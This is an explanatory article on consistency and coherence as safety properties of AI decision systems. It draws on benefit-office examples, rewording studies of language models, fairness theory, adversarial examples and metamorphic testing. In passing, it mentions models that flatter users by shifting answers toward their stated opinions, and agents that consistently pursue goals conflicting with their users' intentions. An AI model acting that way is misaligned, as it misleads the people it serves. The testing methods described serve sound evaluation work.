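# Consistency and Coherence as Safety Properties of AI Decision Systems

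## What consistency, coherence and correctness mean

A decision system is a program or model that takes a description of a case and returns a decision, with or without randomness. Examples include software that calculates pensions and language models that answer questions or approve refunds. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, covers a similar range, from programs that apply a payment formula in legislation to tools that use machine learning for prediction and deliberation.

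A decision system is consistent when it gives equivalent outputs to equivalent inputs. It is coherent when its answers or choices on different questions fit together, so that they jointly obey the rules of logic, probability or rational preference. People can check both properties without knowing the right answer to any of the questions. That is useful wherever the right answer is disputed, costly to establish or still in the future, and it is a large part of why researchers propose consistency and coherence as safety properties of AI systems. "Safety" has its ordinary sense here, the avoidance of harm. (Computer scientists also give "safety property" a formal meaning, which matters for testing.)

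### A benefit office with three systems

Suppose that a law entitles anyone earning under 400 a week to a benefit. An office receives two files, A and B, which state the same facts in different formats, including a weekly income of 350. On either file the claimant is entitled to the money. The office tries three systems:

| System | Threshold in its specification | File A | File B | Consistent? | Conforms to specification? | Correct? |
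|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | pays | refuses | no | on A only | on A only |
| 2 | 300 | refuses | refuses | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 400 | pays | pays | yes | yes | yes |

Files A and B are equivalent inputs, meaning that they differ only in ways that should not affect the decision. System 1 treats them differently, perhaps because it misreads a field in one of the formats, so it is inconsistent. Anyone who knows that the facts are the same can compare the two decisions and tell, without knowing the law, that one is wrong, though not which.

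System 2's fault is instead in its specification, where somebody wrote 300 by mistake. A specification is the written rule, objective or test that a system's builders set out to satisfy. An output conforms if the specification requires it, and is correct if the system's real purpose requires it, even if the specification requires a different one. System 2 refuses both files, so it is consistent and conforms to its specification, but it is wrong.

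System 2 wrongly refuses everyone who earns at least 300 but less than 400, and decides every other case correctly. Resubmitting a file in another format will never reveal this error, and neither will comparing the program with its specification. To find it, someone has to check the law itself. System 2's consistency also doesn't make it less harmful than System 1. If a hundred claimants all earn 350 and half of them apply in each format, System 1 wrongly refuses fifty and System 2 wrongly refuses all hundred.

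A program can also be correct without conforming to its specification. If a programmer noticed the mistake and coded 400 instead of 300 without telling anyone, the program would fail a test against its specification but still pay the right people.

Many purposes are harder to write down than a threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a designer can describe fairly precisely what it means to pick the tiles of a picture that contain a traffic light, but that for many other tasks precise mathematical language does not capture what people intend. A specification can also be right at first and become wrong later. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) investigated a case in which a largely automated system stopped job seekers' income support. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to give officials more discretion over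 whether to cut off a payment. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, nobody updated the system to match, and it went on stopping payments wrongly for over two years.

### Inconsistency in practice

Faults like System 1's are common in language models, and average scores tend to hide them. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model reword factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks. They discarded rewordings that failed automated checks of meaning and gave every remaining version to 13 models with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but up to 47% of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting results from the same model.

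On one set of factual questions, the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an old model, by majority vote across the rewordings was within half a percentage point of its accuracy on the original wordings. But the majority result differed from the original result on 16% of the questions. When the wording changed, the model got some questions wrong that it had got right before and others right that it had got wrong, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the average. An office could miss System 1's fault in the same way if the program misread some files in format A and others in format B, and the office counted only the share of correct decisions in each format.

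The newest models in that study date from 2025. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, on tasks such as customer service, where the model takes actions as well as answering. Models still differed greatly in their sensitivity to rewording, and improvements in the latest ones were generally modest.

Researchers use these terms differently. Rabanser and colleagues use "consistency" only for repeated runs of an identical task, and "robustness" for stability under rewordings, format changes and faulty tools. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction. The definition above covers both repeated runs and rewordings, because an identical copy of a file is the simplest case of an equivalent file.

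### The general form of a consistency rule

Equal treatment of equal cases is one example of a wider kind of requirement. A consistency rule has the form: if the inputs stand in this relation, the outputs must stand in that one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write it as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where the x's are inputs, f is the decision system, P is a relation that people can verify on the inputs, and Q is a relation that they can verify on the outputs. For the benefit office, P is "these two files state the same facts" and Q is "the two decisions are the same".

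Fluri and colleagues also give an example in which the outputs need not be equal. If a forecasting model puts a football team's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%, it must put the team's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or higher, because the team cannot win the cup without surviving the group stage. Here P is "the first event cannot happen without the second" and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second". A model that gives 50% for winning the cup and 40% for surviving the group stage breaks the rule.

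If a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, because the rule is chosen so that the true answers satisfy Q whenever the inputs satisfy P. Answers can also follow the rule and still be wrong. For example, a model that answers 10% and 20% for the same team passes the check, but both figures may be far off.

A benefit office could also use a rule of this second kind. If two claimants' files differ only in income, the system must not pay the higher earner and refuse the lower. Fluri and colleagues ran a comparable test on bail decisions. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions altered to be plainly better or worse. In 78 cases the model denied bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. System 2 would pass the income test on every pair of incomes, even though its threshold is wrong.

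Because a rule concerns several outputs at once, an inspector who reads them one at a time can miss a violation. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use flattery as their example. A language model that shifts its answers towards the user's stated opinion may give a reasonable-looking reply in each conversation, and the fault appears only when someone compares its replies to users with different opinions. They argue that developers should train models directly on the relations between answers, alongside the usual training on single answers.

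### Coherence

The World Cup forecasts involve coherence because they answer two different questions and the laws of probability connect the answers. Philosophers apply the same idea to people's beliefs and intentions. *Fitting Things Together* (Way, 2022) describes coherent attitudes as ones that "fit together right" and contrasts coherence with responding correctly to reasons, for example by believing what the evidence supports.

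The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates the difference with Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will reject the first belief and an anarcho-capitalist the second, but they can agree that Ravi should not hold both. Intentions can also clash, as when someone intends to go to medical school, believes that this requires taking the entrance exam, and does not intend to take it. So can preferences, and decision theory sets out axioms for coherent preferences.

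However, as the encyclopedia also discusses, evidence may leave some latitude, so that 0.60 and 0.61 are both reasonable probabilities for an event. Someone who assigns 0.61 to the event and 0.40 to its not happening has then made two reasonable judgements that add up to 1.01. The pair is incoherent, but neither number is a mistake taken alone. Consistency can fail in the same way. If a law let officials award anything between 50 and 60, an office that paid 50 on file A and 60 on file B would have made two lawful awards and treated identical cases differently. So a broken rule proves that some output is wrong only where each question has a single right answer, and where several answers are acceptable, the objection has to be to the combination of outputs.

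### Bias and variance

The error in numerical outputs can be split statistically into a part that consistency removes and a part that it doesn't. Suppose the true value is 100. A steady system always outputs 80, while a scattered system outputs 80 or 120 with equal chance. Both miss by 20 every time, so both have a mean squared error of 20² = 400.

Bias is the difference between a system's average output and the true value, the part of the error that repeats every time. Variance is the average squared distance of the outputs from their own average, which captures the part that changes from run to run. The two add up:

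mean squared error = bias² + variance

This is because each error is the sum of the output's distance from the system's average and the average's distance from the truth, which is the bias. Squaring that sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, which averages to zero because the outputs' deviations above and below their own average cancel. The steady system has a bias of −20 and no variance, so its average squared error is 400 + 0. The scattered system has no bias, since its average is 100, and its variance is 400, so its average squared error is 0 + 400.

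The two systems have equal error, but the scattered one is easier to repair because averaging many of its runs gives a figure close to 100. Averaging the steady system's runs still gives 80. Making the scattered system consistent removes the error if it always outputs its former average. But if it always outputs 80, the variance falls to 0 while the squared bias rises from 0 to 400, so the error is as large as before.

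*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) applies this decomposition to language models, using versions of it that also work for multiple-choice answers. The paper associates bias with consistent pursuit of the wrong objective and variance with erratic failure, and it calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". The steady system scores 0 and the scattered system scores 1, so error-incoherence is closer to inconsistency in the sense used above. In tests of several models from 2025, the share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Computing it required tasks with known answers, because bias is measured against the correct answer.

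### Why people want consistency

Variance in judgements can be measured without knowing the correct answer. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate this in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with shooting targets seen from behind, where the bullet holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. An observer can see which teams scatter their shots but can't tell whether a tight cluster is on the mark. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that organisations can audit human judgement in a similar way, by giving the same realistic case to several employees who do interchangeable jobs and looking at the spread of their answers. At one insurer, executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10%, but they differed by about 55%.

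People also want similar cases to have similar outcomes. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of asylum cases randomly assigned to American judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Software that applies one rule to everyone removes this variation between judges. According to *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a report from Australia's information commissioner (OAIC), Australian legislators wrote automated decisions into many statutes over 25 years, partly for consistency. Some variation is welcome, such as disagreement among film reviewers, and Kahneman counts only unwanted variation as noise.

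Predictability also matters. Rabanser and colleagues point out that regulators of flight software and nuclear reactors treat variance as a liability even where average performance is acceptable. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may work well as an assistant to someone who checks its work but be unacceptable when it acts alone. Predictable errors also make it easier to find the people affected. Once an official traces one wrong refusal by System 2 to the threshold, they can use the income records to find everyone else the system wrongly refused.

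A consistent system can still be incorrect. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide tells agencies to check that automated decisions are "legal, accurate, fair and consistent", as four separate requirements, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent while pursuing goals that conflict with its user's intentions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that larger language models that answered reworded questions more consistently also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. But among models of up to 15 billion parameters the correlation was −0.51, and some weak models were consistent and mostly wrong.

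Consistency was not enough in System 2's case. The question is when passing consistency checks gives good reason to expect that a system will avoid harm, and what else people need to know about the system when passing them is not enough.

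## Which inputs count as equivalent

Before checking a program for consistency, someone must decide which inputs are equivalent. This decision sorts all possible inputs into groups, and the program passes if it gives the same output for all inputs in each group. Whether a program passes can therefore depend on how the inputs are grouped.

Counting more files as equivalent makes the consistency check stricter. If no two different files are equivalent, any program that always gives the same answer for the same file passes, even one that pays everybody whose surname begins with a vowel. If all files are equivalent, a program passes only if it makes the same decision for everyone, so one that correctly pays people who earn 350 and refuses people who earn 900 fails. A developer whose model scores badly on consistency can therefore raise the score by counting fewer files as equivalent, without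 changing the model.

### Treating like cases alike

Lawyers and philosophers debated which cases count as alike long before anyone tested language models. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that the principle "likes should be treated alike" has no content of its own. Burton (1982), in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, sets out the reasoning. The principle would cover nobody if "alike" meant alike in every respect, since no two people are, and it would require the same treatment for everyone if "alike" meant alike in some respect, since any two people are. "Alike" must therefore mean alike in the respects that matter, and deciding which respects matter requires a standard for who should get what.

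Westen argued that once officials have such a standard, equality adds nothing. If they apply the 400 threshold correctly to each claimant, they will treat like claimants alike without comparing files. Westen concluded that lawyers should stop arguing in terms of equality.

Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that this proves only that equality is insufficient by itself. He argued that the principle is still necessary because without it we would have no basis for saying that treating people differently matters at all. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, answered that the word is empty by its very meaning. The two sides disagree about cases like the office that lawfully awarded 50 on one file and 60 on an identical one, where anyone who objects must be appealing to something besides the standard. Peters (1997) agreed with Westen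 that the traditional principle is a tautology, but identified another principle that is not, under which one person's treatment is itself a reason to treat the next person the same way. That principle gives the office a reason to award 50 again.

Westen's argument also assumes that the standard is fully known. Comparing two decisions is unnecessary only for someone who already knows the right answer to both, and people who test decision systems rarely know the standard that well. Someone who knew only that a file's format is irrelevant could still catch System 1's fault by comparing its decisions.

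Burton objected that rules are no more self-sufficient than equality. If a state makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy, a court deciding whether the constitution protects this as "speech" has to ask whether it is more like making a speech against the governor or more like hanging somebody. Officials face the same difficulty on a smaller scale when deciding whether a loan from a relative is "income". They will probably compare it with wages and gifts, and their answer settles both what the rule means and which files are equivalent. So a written specification doesn't always define in advance which inputs are equivalent.

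Equal treatment can also be unjust. Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, a review of Westen's later book on the subject, repeats the philosopher William Frankena's example of a ruler who boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself, which treats everyone equally but unjustly. Waldron accepts much of Westen's analysis but argues that people often need the idea that all human beings have equal worth to decide which standards are acceptable.

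### Near-equality

Real cases are rarely identical, and people also expect nearly identical cases to turn out nearly the same. It seems harsh to deny a benefit to someone who earns 400.50 when someone who earns 399.50 gets it. An office might therefore require the same decision for any two claimants whose incomes differ by 1 or less.

Under this rule, the office must make the same decision for everyone. If it pays a person who earns 0, it must also pay a person who earns 1, then a person who earns 2, and, after a thousand such steps, a person who earns 1,000. If it starts by refusing the person who earns 1,000, then by the same steps in reverse it must refuse the person who earns 0.

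The chain works because being within 1 unit is not an equivalence relation in the mathematical sense. In an equivalence relation, if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. But 350 is within 1 unit of 351, and 351 is within 1 unit of 352, while 350 and 352 are 2 apart. The office could restore a true equivalence relation by rounding every income to the nearest ten, so that each income belongs to exactly one group. This would bring back the harsh boundary, however, because 394.99 and 395.01 would fall into different groups.

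Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a way round this. They wanted to stop companies from discriminating, for example when choosing which credit card offers to show to whom. Comparing group averages was not enough, because a company can offer equal shares of two groups a good deal and still deliberately pick the wrong members of one of them. So they required similar individuals to be treated similarly, and they made the permitted difference in treatment grow with the difference between the people:

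D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are any two people, and d(x, y) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different they are for the task. M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the system gives x each possible outcome. D is the statistical distance between two such sets, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. When the only outcomes are paying and refusing, D is the difference between the two people's chances of being paid. Mathematicians call a requirement of this form a Lipschitz condition.

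Suppose the office sets d at one hundredth of the difference in income, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of payment may then fall by at most one percentage point for each extra unit of income. The office could pay everyone who earns up to 350, nobody who earns 450 or more, and people in between by lottery, with the chance falling steadily from 100% to 0%. Someone who earns 399 has a 51% chance and someone who earns 400 has a 50% chance. The office no longer has to make the same decision for everybody, because the small permitted differences add up along the chain.

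Randomness alone would not have been enough. If d were 0 for all incomes within 1 unit of each other, neighbours would need exactly equal chances, so everyone along the chain of neighbours would have the same chance.

The lottery has a price. Two people who both earn 400 have equal chances, but if the office draws separately for each of them, half the time it will pay one and refuse the other. Their treatment is equal before the draw and unequal after it. A claimant who loses could also resubmit an identical file until it wins. The office can avoid both problems by drawing one threshold at random between 350 and 450 and applying it to everyone, which leaves each person's chance as it was. The three schemes compare as follows:

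| Scheme | Chance that two people who both earn 400 get different results | Chance that people who earn 399.50 and 400.50 get different results |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 400 | 0% | 100% |
| Separate lottery for each person | 50% | 50% |
| One random threshold for everyone | 0% | 1% |

The single draw moves the cutoff without removing it, though it looks like the best option. Once the office has drawn a threshold of, say, 372, it pays people just below it and refuses people just above it. The chain argument shows that near-identical people must fall on opposite sides of a boundary somewhere, as long as identical people get identical all-or-nothing results and some people are paid and others refused. An office that can pay part of a benefit can avoid this by reducing the amount gradually, but bail and university admission can't be partly granted.

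Fair chances can also conflict with correctness. The law in the example entitles everyone who earns less than 400, yet under either lottery a person who earns 375 has a 25% chance of being refused. Dwork and colleagues point out that a system that ignores the files and gives everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition. They therefore add a measure of loss, which scores how bad each possible outcome for each person is for whoever uses the system, and choose the system with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition. Because the condition and the loss are both linear in the probabilities, linear programming finds the answer efficiently.

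### Who sets the distance

All of this takes d as given, and the mathematics works equally well with a bad distance. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to the distance one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and say that in practice it will probably be only society's best current approximation. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision.

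Westen's argument applies here too, because choosing the distance means making the moral judgement. If the office sets d by income alone, it must treat a single person and a parent of four alike when they earn the same. Dwork and colleagues give a more contested example. Someone who believes that disadvantaged applicants have had less chance to develop their abilities might adjust the distance so that the strongest applicants from a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest applicants from elsewhere, who have higher scores. People who reject that belief would keep the original distance. Each side could then certify that its system treats similar people similarly.

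How precise a comparison should be depends on its purpose. Waldron notes that a scientific balance distinguishes objects of 15.71 and 16.01 ounces, while a grocer's crude scale puts both at one pound. Similarly, IQ tests show large differences between adults, but people who say that all adults are rational enough to have an equal vote think a crude measure is right for that purpose. Someone who wants extra votes for graduates may accept the same facts but disagree about how large a difference should count.

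*Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) asks where the distance should come from, and notes a proposal to use a human arbiter. Researchers have since tried to derive it from people's judgements. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) examines software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Participants saw pairs of defendants whom a given similarity function rated as highly similar but who had received very different risk scores, and were asked whether the difference was fair. If people find such differences fair, the function has probably left out something that matters or included something that doesn't. The researchers compared functions with and without race to examine whether race belongs in the comparison.

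*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) also learns a distance from answers to queries, using statistical models that rank things from comparisons. It calls extracting a distance from observed data "ill-posed" without further context. These methods may recover what the people asked regard as similar, but those people may be wrong, particularly where the public shares a prejudice.

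### Relations that are too coarse

A relation is too coarse if it groups inputs that need different outputs. The best-studied cases come from image recognition. Researchers found that changes too small for people to see could make a model misclassify a picture. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and tried to prevent the errors by training models to give the same answer for every picture within a fixed distance of a training picture. This treats all those pictures as equivalent to the original.

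Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) pointed out an opposite fault in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Networks were also too invariant, keeping their answers under many changes that should have altered them. Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that the training meant to make models robust increased this fault.

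*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains that distance measured in pixels does not match what people see. Suppose a change of size 0.3 can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, while a smudge of size 0.5 leaves it a 3. If a model is trained to ignore only changes smaller than 0.3, the smudge may still fool it. If it is trained to ignore changes up to 0.5, it learns to call the 5 a 3. Any limit therefore risks at least one of these errors.

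The researchers tested this on a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their program altered each image by finding the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copying over parts of the difference. The researchers also altered some images by hand. People then labelled the results, and a change of digit counted only if more than 70% agreed on the new one. One model was mathematically guaranteed to classify 87% of the original test images correctly and to keep those answers under any pixel changes up to a limit of 0.4. On altered images within that limit, the model agreed with people on 60% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. People had changed their answer on 88% of the handmade images, so the model was wrong because it kept its original answer, as guaranteed.

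Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance measure is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Suppose a measure always placed two pictures of the same digit closer together than two pictures of different digits. Given one labelled example of each digit, anyone could then classify every new picture correctly by finding the nearest example. This closely parallels Westen's claim that a complete standard of likeness already contains the standard of treatment. Incomplete standards are much easier to construct. A person can be sure that moving a digit slightly to the left leaves it the same digit without knowing how to tell every 3 from every 5, and practical consistency checks rely on this kind of partial knowledge.

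Later work partly fixed this fault. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) trained a network on both altered images that should keep their label and altered images that should change it. The network became relatively robust to both, provided that training mixed the two kinds instead of using one after the other. People had to label the altered images because the earlier algorithm got some labels wrong. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (Yeats, Darwin and colleagues, 2024) used an image generator to make small changes that altered what a picture showed. Robustly trained models did very badly on these pictures. They were also less accurate and less confident on ordinary pictures that a small change could turn into something else.

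Language models have shown a similar fault. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave models 50 programming problems from a popular practice site, edited the wording, and ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problems. A pass therefore meant that the model had ignored the edit. When the edit reversed a key word, for example from "max" to "min", only 54% of the programs failed the original tests. The share that failed because the model followed the edit is probably even lower, since the models failed around 8–15% of the problems before any editing.

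In another test, the researchers started with a problem that asked for the number of segments in a text, where a segment was an unbroken run of non-space characters. They replaced "characters" with increasingly technical terms, ending with "phonemes" (units of sound) and "morphemes" (units of meaning). All six models still split the text at spaces, apparently because they recognised a familiar problem and gave its usual solution. Three of the models also still solved the original problems about 85% of the time after the researchers deleted 90% of the wording. This fell to about 65% when the researchers also replaced the function's descriptive name with a neutral one.

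It's hard to say whether solving a problem from a tenth of its text is a fault. A model that guesses the missing part correctly is useful, but one that guesses when it should ask will sometimes do the wrong thing. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) turned 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 variants. It required models to keep their answers when the meaning stayed the same, and to refuse or flag questions that had become unanswerable. All four models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, did worse on the variants overall, although the stronger ones handled changes in surface wording well.

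### When different treatment is right

Whether a detail matters depends on the question. A person's age is irrelevant to a question about a clinic's opening hours but may be decisive for one about the dose of a medicine. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) trained a small language model to give equally informative answers to prompts that they treated as equivalent. In one pair, both prompts asked which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI, but one ended with "I am a boy" and the other with "I am a girl". The researchers say that medical guidance should still vary with age, pregnancy and coexisting illnesses, because the medical evidence varies with them.

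In the college example, a woman who mentions her sex may want to hear about scholarships for women, and a model that leaves them out for consistency serves her badly. Prabhune and colleagues themselves suggest that job recommendations might differ between the sexes in places where men and women customarily have different roles. Many people would call that discrimination. Trainers have to take a side in this disagreement when they write the pairs, so training cannot settle it.

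Developers can check whether a model trained to ignore a detail still uses it where it matters. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that standard training with reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. The paper's alternative method rewards the model on matched pairs of prompts that differ only in demographic details. This method reduced the differences between groups, and a separate evaluation on questions where those details should change the answer found that the models still adapted their answers. Testing only pairs that should get matching answers would not have shown whether the models had learned to ignore demographic details everywhere.

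### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

Even when everyone agrees on which inputs are equivalent, a system may be unable to handle all of them correctly. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem of this kind in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. By "consistent reasoning" they mean giving correct answers to all equivalent phrasings of a problem, which is a stronger requirement than consistency as defined earlier.

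In one of their examples, a patient can receive two treatments and needs a total dose of 1. Each treatment delivers its dose at a fixed rate, and the goal is to minimize the total treatment time. If treatment 1 delivers 1/10 per second and treatment 2 delivers 1/2, the best plan is 2 seconds of treatment 2 alone. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose takes equally long, so there are many right answers.

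The trouble arises because a question can give a rate either as a fraction or as a computer program that calculates the rate to any requested precision. Infinitely many programs calculate the same number, and questions that differ only in which of these programs they contain are equivalent because they describe the same problem.

A simplified version of the example, with the rate of treatment 2 fixed at 1/2, illustrates the argument. Suppose first that a system has to accept only one phrasing of each problem. Such a system can always be right. It calculates the rate of treatment 1 more and more precisely until it has established whether the rate is above or below 1/2, and answers accordingly. The calculation would go on forever only if the rate were exactly 1/2, but that problem has just one permitted phrasing, so the programmer can store an answer to it in advance.

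Now the system must accept every phrasing and always answer. The programmer can't store all the phrasings of 1/2, because there are infinitely many and no program can recognise them all. An opponent who has the system's code can exploit this by writing a question in which the program for the rate of treatment 1 contains a copy of the system and runs it on that same question. The program gives the rate as 1/2 until the copy answers. If the copy recommends any use of treatment 1, the program then gives a rate slightly below 1/2, so that treatment 2 alone would have been best. If the copy recommends treatment 2 alone, the program gives a rate slightly above 1/2. Either rate is close enough to 1/2 to agree with all the approximations given so far. The system's answer is wrong in both cases, however much speed or memory it has. The opponent can add irrelevant lines to the program to produce endless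 further questions that the system also gets wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues show that detecting these errors is harder than solving the original problems. No checking program can do it reliably on all inputs, and a randomized one can't guarantee better than coin-flip odds on every input. Working out which group of equivalent phrasings a question belongs to is also strictly harder than answering it. A finite calculation can show that two numbers differ, but it can't confirm that they are equal by comparing digits, because the next digit might always differ.

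The system can avoid this problem if it is allowed to reply "I don't know". It receives a time limit with each question and calculates the rate until then, answering if it finds a difference from 1/2 and otherwise replying "I don't know". Such a system is never wrong, accepts every phrasing and can explain each answer it gives. With enough time, it answers every question in the collection except those in which the rates are equal. It needs the time limit because no program can determine in advance which questions it would eventually be able to answer.

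The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the system always answers, accepts questions of any length, and accepts questions that describe numbers by programs. Bastounis and colleagues argue that any system matching human intelligence should have no length limit, because a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of a string of any length. But the failing question they construct is about as long as the system's code, plus at most 3,300 characters if the code is in MATLAB. They note that the construction needs only the part of the code that handles arithmetic, and that systems will also fail on some shorter questions. For a large language model, the guaranteed failure could still be on a question that no user would ever type.

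The theorem does not prevent a program from handling ordinary rewordings correctly. If every file states a claimant's income in digits, a program can compare it with 400 in a few steps, and the theorem allows it to be right on every file in every format that the office accepts. The theorem therefore does not explain why language models change their answers to factual questions when the wording changes, and it does not excuse developers from fixing that fault. The errors it does guarantee may also be harmless. In the simplified example, the wrong plan takes longer than the best one by an amount too small to measure.

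The paradox's name can also mislead. A system that always recommends treatment 2 is perfectly consistent, but it is wrong whenever treatment 1 is faster. Errors are unavoidable because the system must answer every phrasing. A designer can remove that requirement by limiting which phrasings the system accepts or by letting it decline to answer. A benefit office does both if it accepts claims only on an official form and passes anything its software cannot read to a member of staff.

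## How consistency is tested and measured

Software testers usually run a program on an input and compare the output with the right answer. They call the source of that answer an oracle, which may be a formula, an older program or an expert. Often there is no oracle, or using one is impractical. For example, it is hard to confirm that a route through a large network is the shortest, and no one can yet check a forecast about 2035.

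### Metamorphic testing

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test such programs. The tester chooses a relation that correct outputs must satisfy, called a metamorphic relation, and changes an input in a way that the relation covers. The tester then runs the program on both inputs and checks whether the two outputs satisfy the relation. A metamorphic relation is a consistency rule in the sense defined earlier.

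Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2004), in *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*, illustrate the steps with a program that calculates sines. The program gives 0.8415 for 57.3 degrees, and a tester with no other source of sines can't tell whether that is right. But the sine of an angle equals the sine of 180 degrees minus that angle, so the tester also runs the program on 122.7 degrees. The program gives 0.8402 instead of 0.8415, so it has a fault.

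In the 1998 paper, a passed test is a starting point for more tests. One example is a program that finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the number. The faulty version discards one entry too many whenever it moves to the upper half. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and asked for 25, it looks at 15, discards 18 along with the lower half, and still correctly finds 25 in sixth place. The tester then searches for the neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be in fifth and seventh place, and the program reports that neither is in the list.

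Checking only cases with known answers can miss a fault. Chen, Kuo and colleagues describe a faulty sine program that gave correct results for 0, 30, 45, 60 and 90 degrees, the angles whose sines people know by heart. They applied ten relations to each of these five angles, and 25 of the 50 checks failed. One relation failed at all five angles and two failed at none, so whether a check finds the fault depends heavily on which relation it uses.

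The same paper reports an experiment on which relations work best, using 21 faulty versions of a program that finds shortest paths. The most effective relation, also among the simplest, was that swapping the start and the destination must leave the distance unchanged. The swap makes the program search the network in the opposite direction, so a fault is unlikely to produce the same wrong distance twice. Renumbering the points in the network was less effective, because the program then runs much the same search and tends to give the same wrong distance.

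Testers have since applied the method to language models. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that labels texts as positive or negative, where replacing a word with a synonym should leave the label unchanged. Once someone has written such a relation, a computer can generate any number of tests from it, and nobody has to supply the right answers. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) calls this the method's main economic advantage and lists Meta, NASA and Google among its users. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three language models with only 36 relations. A relation that is too coarse will still mislead testers, for example if a supposed synonym changes the tone of a sentence.

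### Why one run is not enough

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines "safety property" as computer scientists use the term. Roughly, a requirement on a program's runs is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point in a single run and nothing later in that run can undo it. For example, a program breaks the rule "never pay more than 500" the moment it pays 600, and a monitor that watches each payment can block that payment.

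Consistency is not a safety property in this sense, because a violation lies in a pair of decisions rather than in a single run. Suppose a monitor watches as System 1, the benefit program that misreads one file format, refuses file B. That run doesn't break the consistency rule, since a consistent program could also refuse file B if it refused file A too. An office could treat its whole log as one long run and search it for mismatches, but it would find them only where both versions of a file happened to arrive.

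*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) defines a category that fits consistency requirements. An ordinary property separates permitted runs of a system from forbidden ones, while a hyperproperty separates permitted systems from forbidden ones, based on the set of all runs each system could produce. Many security rules are hyperproperties. For example, if secret data must not leak, two runs that differ only in the secret data must look the same to an outsider. The rule that two files with the same facts must get the same decision has the same form.

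Two runs can show that a program breaks either rule, and a rule that connects four forecasts takes four runs. But no small set of runs can prove that a program violates a requirement to agree with itself on 99% of all pairs of files, so testers can only estimate the rate. The same is true of rules about probabilities, such as the one the benefit lottery follows.

For rules that a fixed number of runs can break, programmers can use a method called self-composition, which Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk developed in 2004 for checking information leaks. They join two copies of a program into one larger program, with separate memory for each copy:

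assume facts(A) = facts(B); a := decide(A); b := decide(B); check a = b

A single run of the larger program contains both decisions, so ordinary tools for proving programs correct can check for a mismatch between them. Such a tool could prove that System 2 is consistent even though its threshold is wrong.

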